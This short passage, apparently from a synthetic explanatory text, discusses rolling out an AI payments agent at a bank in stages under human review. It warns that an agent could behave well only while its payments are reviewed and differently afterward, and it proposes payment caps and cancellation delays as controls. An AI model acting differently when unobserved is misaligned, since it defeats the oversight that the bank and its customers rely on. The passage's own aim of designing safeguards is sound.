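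It is best to raise the stakes in stages too, with a person approving each large payment at first. This gives better evidence than shadow mode because approved payments have real outcomes, and fraudsters will start to target the agent while someone is still checking its work. If the reviewer approves 95% of the agent's proposals, the agent also has good reason to expect each one to take effect.

But an agent that behaves well because its payments are reviewed would pass this stage and could behave differently once the reviews end. A longer run of clean payments under review would not rule this out. The bank can limit the loss by capping what the agent may pay without approval and delaying large payments long enough for someone to cancel them.
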